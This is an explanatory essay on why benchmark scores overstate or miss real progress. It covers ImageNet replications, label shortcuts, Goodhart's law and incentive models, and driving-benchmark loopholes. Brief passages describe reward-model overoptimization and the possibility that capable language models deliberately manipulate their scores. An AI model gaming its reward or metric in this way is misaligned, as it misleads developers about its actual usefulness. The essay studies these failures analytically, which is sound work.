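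Borji disputed the size of the drop. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet photographs often include other things, so it can be unclear which object the model should name. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and tested the models on only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap to ImageNet remained, and Borji still considered ObjectNet a serious challenge. Cropping makes the comparison with ImageNet fairer but the test less realistic, since people who point a phone at an object don't usually draw a box around it first.

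Neither side's figures show much overfitting. ObjectNet scores rose along with ImageNet scores between 2012 and 2018, and the large gap between them stayed about the same size. AlexNet already had this gap, before most of the tuning to ImageNet had taken place, so the gap seems to come mostly from the difference in distribution between the two datasets.

A broader study from 2020 had similar results for the models of that time. Borji reports that Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including natural shifts, which are differences between one collection of real photographs and another. How well a model coped with artificial distortions, such as added noise, did not reliably predict how well it coped with natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped but did not close the gap completely.

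### How current models score

More varied training data have since closed most of that gap on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a vision model from Meta that learned to match 5.4 billion web images to their accompanying text, then trained more briefly on video. It classifies a photograph by picking the class name that fits best, without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Google's SigLIP 2 works similarly. The table compares the largest versions of both with ResNet-152.

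| Model | ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 29% | not tested |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

From ResNet-152 to Perception Encoder, scores rose by 7 points on ImageNet and 59 points on ObjectNet. The ImageNet score therefore missed most of the improvement, whereas overfitting would have exaggerated it. Perception Encoder now scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, though the two benchmarks cover different numbers of classes, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

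Perception Encoder still scores about 5 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the old ones. It never trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, so this drop is further evidence that the new images are harder. However, its developers used ImageNet scores to compare designs, so the old images may have had some influence on the design they chose.

ObjectNet is also no longer a fresh test. Barbu and colleagues forbade training on it and put a one-pixel red border around every image so that people could find copies in training sets. But developers can still check their ObjectNet scores while designing a model. Perception Encoder reports that adding video data raised its ObjectNet score by about a point, and lists this among several results supporting that design choice.

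### Patterns in the labels

ImageNet's labelling procedure also created shortcuts. Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images and asked workers to label every distinct object from a short list of plausible labels and to identify the main one. They found that 2,156 images contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers picked a main object that differed from the ImageNet label.

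Models still predicted the ImageNet label for those images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. One example is the pickelhaube class, named after a spiked German helmet. Its photographs often show a man in military uniform, and people tend to name the uniform rather than the helmet. Photographs in the uniform class rarely include the helmet, so a model can learn to answer "pickelhaube" whenever both appear. This raises its ImageNet score without making it better at judging what a photograph mainly shows.

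The original workers could not have prevented this, because they judged one label at a time and did not know what the other classes were. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated that procedure with other labels, they found that for nearly 40% of images, workers selected some other label at least as often as the ImageNet one. In such cases, the label depends on which search returned the image. Some classes also overlap in meaning, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". Even the best models did little better than chance at distinguishing the most confusing pairs of classes, and Tsipras and colleagues wondered whether anyone could raise accuracy on those pairs without overfitting to the test set.

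A replication like that of Recht and colleagues can't reveal these patterns. They used the same kind of search and asked workers the same question, so the same shortcuts should work on the new images. The chest drains in the X-ray example were a shortcut of this kind.

Labelling faults can also make scores too low. When Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the image, models did about as well on images with several objects as on those with one. Human annotators accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as ImageNet's own labels. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), one model scored 77% on the original validation set and 87% on a cleaned version, and no model consistently led on both. As a model's score on the original labels approaches 100%, the model must at some point start learning the mistakes in those labels.

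### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

Moritz Hardt argues that critics of ImageNet should look at how it ranks models rather than at their absolute scores. He thinks the ranking should carry over to other data, and that this matters more because researchers mainly use benchmarks to decide which ideas to keep. He accepts that absolute scores don't carry over. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from a large web collection by searching only the captions, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new version. They attribute this to how the images were selected. ImageNet's workers looked at the images themselves, which favoured simple, stereotypical pictures, whereas selecting by caption allows more variety.

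Earlier studies had found that model rankings were stable, but they tested models trained on ImageNet on new images of the same classes. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set out to build a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible. They took 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", and selected 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. No human checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a classifier could tell which one an image came from 97% of the time.

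They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. Each design got the same limited budget for tuning its settings, which made it harder for the researchers to steer the results towards the order they expected. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Their relative gains also matched, with the best design scoring about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

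This is good evidence that the major advances of the ImageNet years were general improvements in image classifier design. If the new designs had only suited ImageNet's dog breeds and tidy photographs, they would probably have lost their lead on ImageNot.

However, a stable ranking doesn't rule out overfitting. Both of the cat-and-dog app's measures ranked this year's version above last year's, even though most of the new version's benchmark gain was overfitting. The size of the gains also has to carry over. It did carry over from ImageNet to ImageNot, with a correlation of 0.99 between relative scores on the two datasets.

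Progress on ImageNet did not carry over to some other datasets. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined image collections gathered for practical purposes, such as identifying wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. It compared designs that came after VGG, a network from 2014. On most of the datasets, an extra ten points on ImageNet brought less than half a point. The gain was about one point on the wildlife photographs and about three on a set of microscope images of proteins. Some datasets may leave little room for improvement because every model already does well on them, so small gains don't necessarily mean that the designs overfitted. Still, people with those tasks got little from the later progress on ImageNet.

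The ranking of models can also change from one dataset to another. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen network designs on several datasets. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on the Insects dataset, but tended to do worse than the rest on Powerline. Salaudeen and Hardt chose landmark designs that had already proved useful to many people, so their sample may have favoured designs that work well on many datasets.

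Rankings are least reliable when models score close together. *Perception Encoder* compares Meta's model with Google's CoCa, which scores 0.9 points higher on ImageNet but 5.5 points lower on ObjectNet. The paper suggests that the proprietary data behind models like CoCa were probably tuned for ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model trailed two rivals by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the ImageNet validation set but nearly matched them on the images that Recht and colleagues collected. Salaudeen and Hardt warn that they can't reliably tell apart designs whose error bars overlap.

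A buyer choosing between models mainly needs the ranking. A ten-point lead on ImageNet is a reasonable guide if the buyer's photographs are fairly similar to ImageNet's. A one-point lead is too small to rely on, so it would be safer to test both models on a few hundred of the buyer's own images. The buyer still needs to know the level of accuracy to decide whether any of the models is worth having.

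A regulator needs to know a model's accuracy, not just its rank. Suppose a rule required image classifiers to be at least 80% accurate. The best model in the study by Recht and colleagues would have passed on the original ImageNet images with 82.9% and failed on the replica with 72.2%. Its top-three rank on both sets wouldn't help a regulator decide whether to approve it.

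## Why should a more realistic metric leave less to exploit?

Developers tune a system by trying changes and keeping those that raise its score. Some of these changes also make the system better in use, but others raise only the score, and developers can't tell which are which from the score alone. Suppose the company with the cat-and-dog app tries two changes. One brightens dark photographs before the app classifies them. The other makes the app rely on a watermark that a cat breeders' website prints on its pictures. Relying on the watermark would raise the score on a benchmark of website photographs, where brightening would hardly matter. If the benchmark used users' photographs instead, which don't have the watermark, only the brightening would raise the score.

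The general argument for realism is that tuning keeps whatever raises the score, and the closer a metric is to real use, the fewer changes raise the score without also improving performance in real use. More of the tuning therefore goes into changes that improve that performance.

The claim that a more realistic metric rewards fewer useless changes is the easiest to doubt, because the effect depends on how easy those changes are to find as well as how many exist. A realistic metric with one loophole that everyone finds in a week could mislead developers more than an artificial metric with dozens of obscure ones.

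### How much of a high score carries over

The simplest mathematical version of the argument treats tuning as selection. Suppose a developer has a large number of candidate systems and picks one by its score. Put the score and the target on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. If the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that the link between them is a straight line plus random scatter, then

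average target value of systems with score m = r × m

A system three standard deviations above average on the score beats all but about one candidate in 740. If the correlation r between score and target is 0.5, that system is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the target. If r is 0.9, it is 2.7 above. The score therefore exceeds the target by an average of 1.5 standard deviations with the poor metric and 0.3 with the good one.

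With a better metric, the developer also needs to search less. With r at 0.9, the developer could get the same 1.5 on the target by picking a system that scores only 1.67 standard deviations above average, which about one candidate in 21 does. The choice is also safer, because with r at 0.5 about 4% of systems that score 3 are worse than average on the target, and with r at 0.9 practically none are.

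In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the score as the target plus an independent error. The correlation between score and target is then r = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the error's variance divided by the target's. The error's variance is three times the target's at r = 0.5 and about a quarter of it at r = 0.9. In this model, making a metric more realistic means shrinking the error.

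El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the correlation gets weaker among the top scorers. In the bell-curve case, a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.54 among the top 1% of systems by score, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.18. This is one reason a benchmark that separates good systems from bad ones can rank the leaders poorly. But picking a higher scorer still helps on average, and they regard this weakening as only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

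### When a few errors are very large

Real scoring procedures sometimes produce extreme errors, which would be very rare if errors followed a bell curve. For example, most systems' scores might be off by a point or two, while one system in a thousand exploits a bug in the scoring program and gets full marks.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a case with somewhat larger errors. The target can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common than under a bell curve. At first, choosing systems with higher scores improves the target. Once the score passes 1, choosing higher scores only selects for larger errors, and the average target value stops rising. It stops at about 0.66 if the overall correlation between score and target is 0.5, and at about 0.86 if the correlation is 0.9, compared with an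 average of 0.5 for an unselected system. The better metric therefore still leads to a higher target value, but with either metric, more tuning eventually stops helping.

The problem is worse if the error follows a power law, which makes enormous errors even more common. If the error's tail is also thicker than the target's, the score and the target become negatively correlated among top scorers, so pushing the score higher makes the target worse. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the smallest fraction of candidates one can safely select is roughly √(1/r² − 1), where r is the overall correlation between score and target. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about the top half. Safely selecting only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995.

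I would not take these limits literally for any particular benchmark, since nobody knows the shape of its errors that precisely.

They do show that a high correlation is not enough if a metric allows a few huge errors. A loophole that only one system in a thousand uses barely changes the correlation across all the systems, but a developer would pick that system.

### Why the correlation may not survive tuning

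A correlation describes the systems that existed when somebody measured it. Suppose that across last year's language models, scores on a trivia quiz correlate at 0.9 with how useful lawyers find the models, probably because developers with more data and computing power do better at both. If a developer now trains a model on thousands of trivia questions, its quiz score will rise, but lawyers will probably not notice a difference. The correlation was accurate for last year's models, but it couldn't show what would happen when a developer trained a model specifically to do well on the quiz.

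*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the example of a division whose accounting earnings may rise and fall with the whole firm's share price because both follow the business cycle. If the firm pays the division's managers according to those earnings, they have a reason to neglect long-term work, which affects the share price but not this year's earnings. Gibbons credits the economist George Baker with the general point that a performance measure is valuable if it leads people to do valuable things, which a high correlation with value doesn't guarantee.

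The 3r calculation is therefore safest when a developer is choosing among existing systems. When developers build new systems to raise the score, we have to ask what work the metric leads them to do. Economists have studied the same question about employees.

### What a partial measure does to effort

The standard treatment is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In its model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The efforts produce a benefit B for the employer and a personal cost C for the employee. The employer sees only noisy signals of the efforts and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals.

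Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If effort on basic skills takes effort away from the rest, the best bonus is smaller than the value of basic skills alone would suggest. When the test has no noise, the formula comes down to

bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the cost function, is how much effort on thinking skills a teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each extra hour on basic skills displaces 0.6 hours on thinking skills, the best bonus rate is 0.4. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the ratio is negative and the best rate is above 1.

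Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A builder is remodeling a house, and the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. A job done without any attention to detail is worthless. The builder doesn't mind which task the effort goes into and will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder would put all the effort into speed, so the owner should pay a fixed wage. The result is extreme because the model lets the builder shift effort freely between tasks, but it doesn't depend on the builder disliking risk.

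### How much value a distorted metric loses

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties. Distortion is how far the work the measure encourages differs from the work that is valuable, and risk is how noisy the measure is. A two-task version of this model is simple enough to work out by hand.

In Gibbons's notation, a₁ and a₂ are the effort that goes into each task, the value of the work is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the metric is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ plus noise. Effort costs the employee ½a₁² + ½a₂². If the employer pays b for each point on the metric, the employee chooses efforts bg₁ and bg₂. The employee therefore divides effort between the tasks in proportion to g₁ and g₂, whatever f₁ and f₂ are.

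Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). With a perfect metric, the employee would put 1 unit of effort into each, producing a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. A narrow metric that counts only the first task has g = (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 1, and the employee puts 1 unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. This produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, for a surplus of ½, or 50% of what was attainable.

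A more realistic metric might count both tasks but give the second slightly too little weight, g = (1, 0.8). The best bonus rate is then about 1.1, giving efforts of about 1.10 and 0.88 and a surplus of 0.988, about 99% of the maximum. Most of the benefit of realism therefore comes well before the metric is perfect, because moving a little effort to the wrong task reduces the surplus very little.

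Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives the general formula. Without noise, the share of attainable value is

(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / [(f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)]

This is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. Baker had proposed the cosine itself as a measure of alignment, and Budde squares it so that it equals the share of value secured.

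The same formula covers shortcuts. Suppose only the first task is valuable, f = (1, 0), but the metric counts a useless second one equally, g = (1, 1). The share is again 50%, so rewarding something useless can do as much harm as ignoring something useful. If the useless activity raises the score three times as fast as the useful one, g = (1, 3), the share drops to 10%. A single loophole can therefore bring the share close to zero if it raises the score fast enough.

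A metric's usefulness depends on the work it encourages, which can differ from what one would guess by comparing the metric with the target. Budde shows this by letting the tasks affect each other. If effort on one task makes the other easier, a narrow metric that counts only the first of two valuable tasks can secure 75% instead of 50%. If the tasks compete to the same degree, it secures only 25%. ImageNet may be a favourable case. Its photographs and labels are very different from most practical uses, but raising the score seems to have required generally better designs, since the same designs also came out ahead on ImageNot's very different images.

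### When noise cancels the advantage

Realistic measurements are often noisier than artificial ones. In the employment model, noise is costly because employees dislike unpredictable income and employers have to compensate them for it. This cost depends on the employee's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the noise, and Budde's formula adds that product, the noise term, to g₁² + g₂² in the denominator.

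The table compares the two metrics from the example with equally valuable tasks. The narrow metric has no noise, and the realistic one has a varying amount.

| Noise term of the realistic metric | Share secured by the realistic metric (1, 0.8) | Share secured by the narrow metric (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 35% | 50% |

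Above 1.6, the employer does better with the narrow metric. If the narrow metric were noisy too, with a noise term of 0.5, the break-even point would rise to about 3.2.

Some evidence suggests that employers think this way. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined bonus contracts for car dealership managers. Firms seemed to choose the best available measure, judged by risk, distortion and openness to manipulation, and then to add others to balance the managers' attention across tasks. If noise makes incentives costly, firms in uncertain businesses should also use less performance pay, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) argues that the evidence for this is weak.

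All of this applies to AI developers only by analogy, because a company tuning a model isn't an employee with a wage contract, and a training procedure isn't averse to risk. The part that carries over best is that developers put people and computing power where the score rises fastest.

The problem is also worse for AI because the employer in the model limits the damage from a bad metric by lowering the bonus, and nobody does that for a public leaderboard. In the example with the fast shortcut, the best bonus rate is only 0.1. If the rate were fixed at 1, the employee would put 1 unit of effort into the useful task and 3 into the useless one, producing a value of 1 at a cost of 5.

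Even when developers are not risk-averse, noise does harm by leading them to pick the wrong system. Suppose a realistic metric would correlate at 0.9 with the target if measured without noise, and a narrow, noiseless one correlates at 0.5. Random noise lowers the realistic metric's correlation to 0.9/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true scores. Once v exceeds 2.24, the realistic metric is the worse guide. This is a particular concern for crashes, because they are rare. More data can solve the problem, though it would not make a narrow metric less narrow, because v shrinks as the number of test items or miles grows.

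### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Metrics fail under optimization for different reasons, though we have so far treated their error as a single quantity. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together. A more realistic metric helps with some of them much more than with others.

**Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average, but they won't be the best players available. This is the effect in the 3r calculation, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. A more realistic metric reduces the effect to the extent that it reduces the error. Choosing the best of many versions on one set of test items also selects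 for luck, which is an error of the same kind, and realism does not reduce it.

The **extremal** effect occurs when a relationship between metric and target that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. The cause can be a simplified model whose errors were too small to notice in ordinary data, or a real change in conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so that the readings no longer track the damage the wind does. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the extremal and regressional effects to that between extrapolation and interpolation, and considers the extremal effect harder to anticipate.

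A more realistic metric reduces the need to extrapolate but doesn't remove it. A company that scores its app on users' photographs doesn't have to extrapolate from tidy website pictures. But heavy tuning can produce systems unlike any that people have checked before. For example, if real users rate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers to their own questions, their ratings might be reliable while its mistakes are obvious but become unreliable once its answers are so polished that users can't find the mistakes.

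**Causal.** A metric and a target may be correlated because a third factor affects both, or through a chain of causes that a developer can bypass. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers by predicting how good they are. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A reward model could then give higher scores to longer answers, and tuning a language model against it would produce longer answers that are no better.

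Realism probably helps most here. A metric that measures the outcome itself leaves fewer ways to raise the score without achieving that outcome. If the score depended on whether users solved their problem, for example, padding an answer wouldn't raise it. Changing the record always remains possible, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who alters pupils' grades.

Causal effects can also arise when everyone understands the relationship correctly, because acting on it changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building many windmills where the wind is strong slows the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar argument about systems that recommend videos or posts. In their simulation, recommendations gradually change what the user likes, which a test on a fixed dataset can't capture. Data from real users would not be enough, because the test also has to let the system's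 actions affect what happens next, as simulated driving does when the other cars respond.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals exploits the metric. A common story, which may not be true, says that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Realistic inputs would not have helped, because every snake people handed in was a real dead cobra. A measure closer to what the officials wanted, such as the number of snakebites, would have made breeding pointless, but it would have given people a reason to misreport bites. So realistic scoring removes some schemes and leaves others, and people have more reason to look for those when more money depends on the score.

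The scaling-laws study left out adversarial effects because the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. It warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection seems historically fair, since Goodhart was writing about patterns that collapsed and the regressional effect only weakens them. The regressional effect still belongs here because it is the one that remains when nothing else has gone wrong.

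### Real tasks with a narrow scoring rule

A benchmark can look realistic and still have a bad metric. Gibbons retells the case of Sears, the American retailer, which paid mechanics in its repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The cars, customers and money were all real, but mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair business there. In the two-task model, the metric put a lot of weight on selling repairs and none on whether the car needed them.

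AI researchers often take more care over the data than over the scoring rule. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Most of the common metrics hardly distinguished between types of mistake. Plain accuracy is one example, and as with the cat-and-dog app, more representative data doesn't fix this problem.

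### When a controlled test is more useful

The other main objection is that evaluators don't always need realism. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations meant to understand a learning method from those meant to predict how a system will do in a particular application. They relate this to Hooker's 1995 contrast between scientific and competitive testing. Hooker argued that finding out which method wins is not science. Hutchinson and colleagues don't go that far, since engineers have good reasons to want to know which system works best, but they agree that the two purposes call for different tests.

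The cause of a failure is often hard to find with a realistic test, because many things vary at once. When the cat-and-dog app gets 15 of every 100 photographs from users wrong, the dark ones may also be the blurred ones, and people who photograph their pets at night may own different breeds. To find the cause, the company could photograph the same twenty cats at ten levels of brightness and keep everything else the same. No user would send in such a set, but if accuracy fell sharply at the darkest levels, the company would know what to fix, which it couldn't learn from the 85% accuracy alone.

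ObjectNet's randomly chosen rooms and rotations also made its photographs less realistic than ordinary ones, but they let the researchers measure the effect of each condition separately.

Controlled tests are easy to exploit if they become targets, since a developer could train the app on photographs of those twenty cats. Developers can sensibly use controlled tests to find faults and a realistic metric to decide whether a fix is worth keeping. They then gain little by tuning to the controlled test, because no decision depends on its score.

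## What changed when self-driving research stopped scoring plans against recordings?

End-to-end driving systems use one network to turn sensor data into a planned path. Until recently, researchers mostly tested these systems on recordings of human drivers, without letting them drive. The system proposed where to go next, and researchers scored the proposal by its distance from the human's path. In 2023, two groups found that a small network that used no camera data could match the leading systems on this score. Many researchers now also use tests in which the plan steers a simulated car.

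### How open-loop testing works

The recordings usually came from nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 twenty-second scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The cars carried cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), which describes a newer benchmark of the same name, datasets like nuScenes were made for tasks such as detecting objects, so their creators prioritized visual variety over difficult driving decisions.

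At each test moment, the system receives recent sensor data and proposes the car's positions over the next three seconds. The path error is the average distance, in metres, between each proposed position and where the human-driven car was at that time. Evaluators also compute a collision rate by placing a car-sized box at each proposed position and checking whether it overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

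This kind of test is open-loop because the system's output never affects its next input. Suppose a system steers slightly too far to the right, so the car would drift 10 centimetres a second. After three seconds it would be 30 centimetres off, a small path error. The next test moment starts from the recording again, where the human has kept the car in the middle of the lane, so the system can make the same mistake hundreds of times and still score well. On a real road, if the system never corrected the drift, the car would be three metres off course after half a minute.

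Other road users don't react either. If the system proposes cutting in front of another car, that car continues along its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. The path error can also penalise good driving. If the human overtook a cyclist and the system proposes waiting behind, the two paths may be many metres apart even though both are safe.

### The shortcut that needed no cameras

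*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a system could score without images, a map or information about other road users. Its network received only 21 numbers, describing the car's recent positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right.

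The small network's average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with published errors of 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two prominent camera-based systems. With only the past positions and headings, the small network's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration and velocity cut it to 0.35, and adding the command cut it to 0.29. The command revealed part of the answer, because researchers derived it from the recording. It was "turn left" if the human driver was about to move more than two metres to the left within three seconds. However, VAD and UniAD received the same command.

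The small network had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check's error was much larger than that difference. Because it divided the scene into half-metre squares, it reported collisions in about 2% of the human drives, although the human drivers had hit nothing.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past positions, which reflect the human driver's own choices. Their network still had an error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for a version of UniAD whose planner also received the car's own motion. Without any data on the car's motion, VAD had an error of 1.25 metres and UniAD 1.03, both worse than the 0.83 of a rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed.

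The main reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where the car's current motion is usually a good guide to its position three seconds later. VAD seems to have learned to rely on that motion. When Li and colleagues blanked all its camera images, it could no longer detect any objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed reading and left the images unchanged, the error rose to 3.19 metres. As with the chest drains in the X-ray example, fresh test data of the same kind would not have exposed this shortcut.

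Li and colleagues also found a case where tuning for one metric made driving worse in another way. UniAD's developers had added a final step that adjusts the planned path to avoid other road users. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it raised the rate at which paths crossed the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%. Neither standard metric counted these crossings.

### Letting the plan steer the car

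In a closed-loop test, the system's plan moves the car and the surroundings respond. A recording alone can't support this, because the cameras need to show the view from wherever the car ends up. Researchers therefore use simulators such as CARLA, which draws its streets with computer graphics.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, built a closed-loop benchmark on CARLA with 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each route contains one of 44 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and each scenario appears on five routes with different towns and weather. A test drive works as follows:

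1. The simulator generates the readings that the car's cameras and other sensors would give at its current position.
2. The system uses these readings, and a signal showing where the route goes, to plan a path.
3. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.
4. The simulator moves the car a fraction of a second forward and moves the other road users, who can react to it.
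5. The cycle starts again from the new position, until the car finishes the route, gets stuck or runs out of time.

If a system drifts to the right, its next images now show the road from slightly off-centre. That view may be rare in training data from good drivers, so the system's next plan may be even worse.

The main metric is the driving score. For each route, it multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every infraction. The factor for running a red light is 0.7, so a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 after running one red light and 44.1 after running two. These scores are then averaged over all routes. A second metric, the success rate, is the share of routes the car finishes in time without any infraction.

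Jia and colleagues tested Zhai and colleagues' small network alongside camera-based systems. They measured each system's path error over two seconds instead of three, using 50 recorded drives from the simulator, and how well it drove on the 220 routes.

| System | Path error (metres) | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-motion network, no cameras | 3.64 | 18.05 | 0% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 42.35 | 15.0% |
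| UniAD (larger version) | 0.73 | 45.81 | 16.4% |
| TCP (path-planning version) | 1.70 | 59.90 | 30.0% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.22 | 33.1% |

The own-motion network completed no route without an infraction. But it also had by far the largest path error, so comparing its plans with recordings exposed it too. Jia and colleagues had deliberately included more turns and other manoeuvres than nuScenes has, and on these data the car's past motion was a much poorer guide to its future path. More varied recordings would probably have been enough to catch this particular shortcut.

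Closed-loop testing changed the ranking of the camera-based systems more. TCP's path error was more than twice UniAD's, but its driving score was 14 points higher. TCP and DriveAdapter had the advantage of learning partly from the internal features of an expert program with access to the simulator's exact traffic data. This made them better drivers than UniAD, but the improvement wasn't visible in their path errors. Jia and colleagues concluded that a very large path error indicates a problem with a system, but that the metric can't reliably compare systems that fit the data well.

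Newer tests have not stopped systems from relying on their own speed readings. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero while the car was moving, and its driving score on Bench2Drive fell from 44 to 15. The score of a system they designed to depend less on this input still fell from 49 to 20. These drops show that the camera images were not enough to correct the error, but they don't prove that the systems ignore the road, because a false speed reading would cause problems for any sensible planner.

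### Shortcuts inside the simulator

Bench2Drive has its own flaws. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple program that ignores every sensor, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next navigation point on the route. On a ten-route subset that developers often use, it got a driving score of 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD.

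Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's own software. The standard controller was supposed to follow the path the system planned, but under some conditions it steered towards the next navigation point instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. They also found that the benchmark placed navigation points much further ahead than the training data did. After they corrected this as well, UniAD reached 26.1 and VAD 59.3.

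Closed-loop testing required the systems to drive, but for two of the eight that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, the score still included driving that the controller did for them. The other six don't pass their planned paths to that controller. Several newer systems do far better than the constant-speed program. TFv6, for instance, scored 94.5 on the full set of 220 routes and completed 86% of them without an infraction.

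The benchmark's comfort metric had a worse problem, which was that it in effect rewarded cars for standing still. It divides a drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving. A stationary car always passes, and coding errors, such as using the wrong sampling rate, made nearly every moving segment fail. Across eight systems, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. VAD and UniAD, which had the two highest comfort scores, were stationary nearly half the time. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance travelled instead of time, which reduced the correlation to 0.06.

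### Better scoring without a closed loop

Closed-loop tests take hours of computing for each system, and simulated images look different from real ones. NAVSIM is a compromise that keeps real images and replaces path error with a score based on what would happen if the car followed the plan. The system plans once, for four seconds. A simplified overhead simulation then moves the car along that plan while everyone else follows their recorded paths. The score for each scene is

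score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Progress compares how far the car gets along the route with an estimate of how far it could safely go. Time to collision measures whether it keeps a safe margin from other vehicles. A plan that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.92, but a plan scores zero if the car is at fault in a collision with another vehicle.

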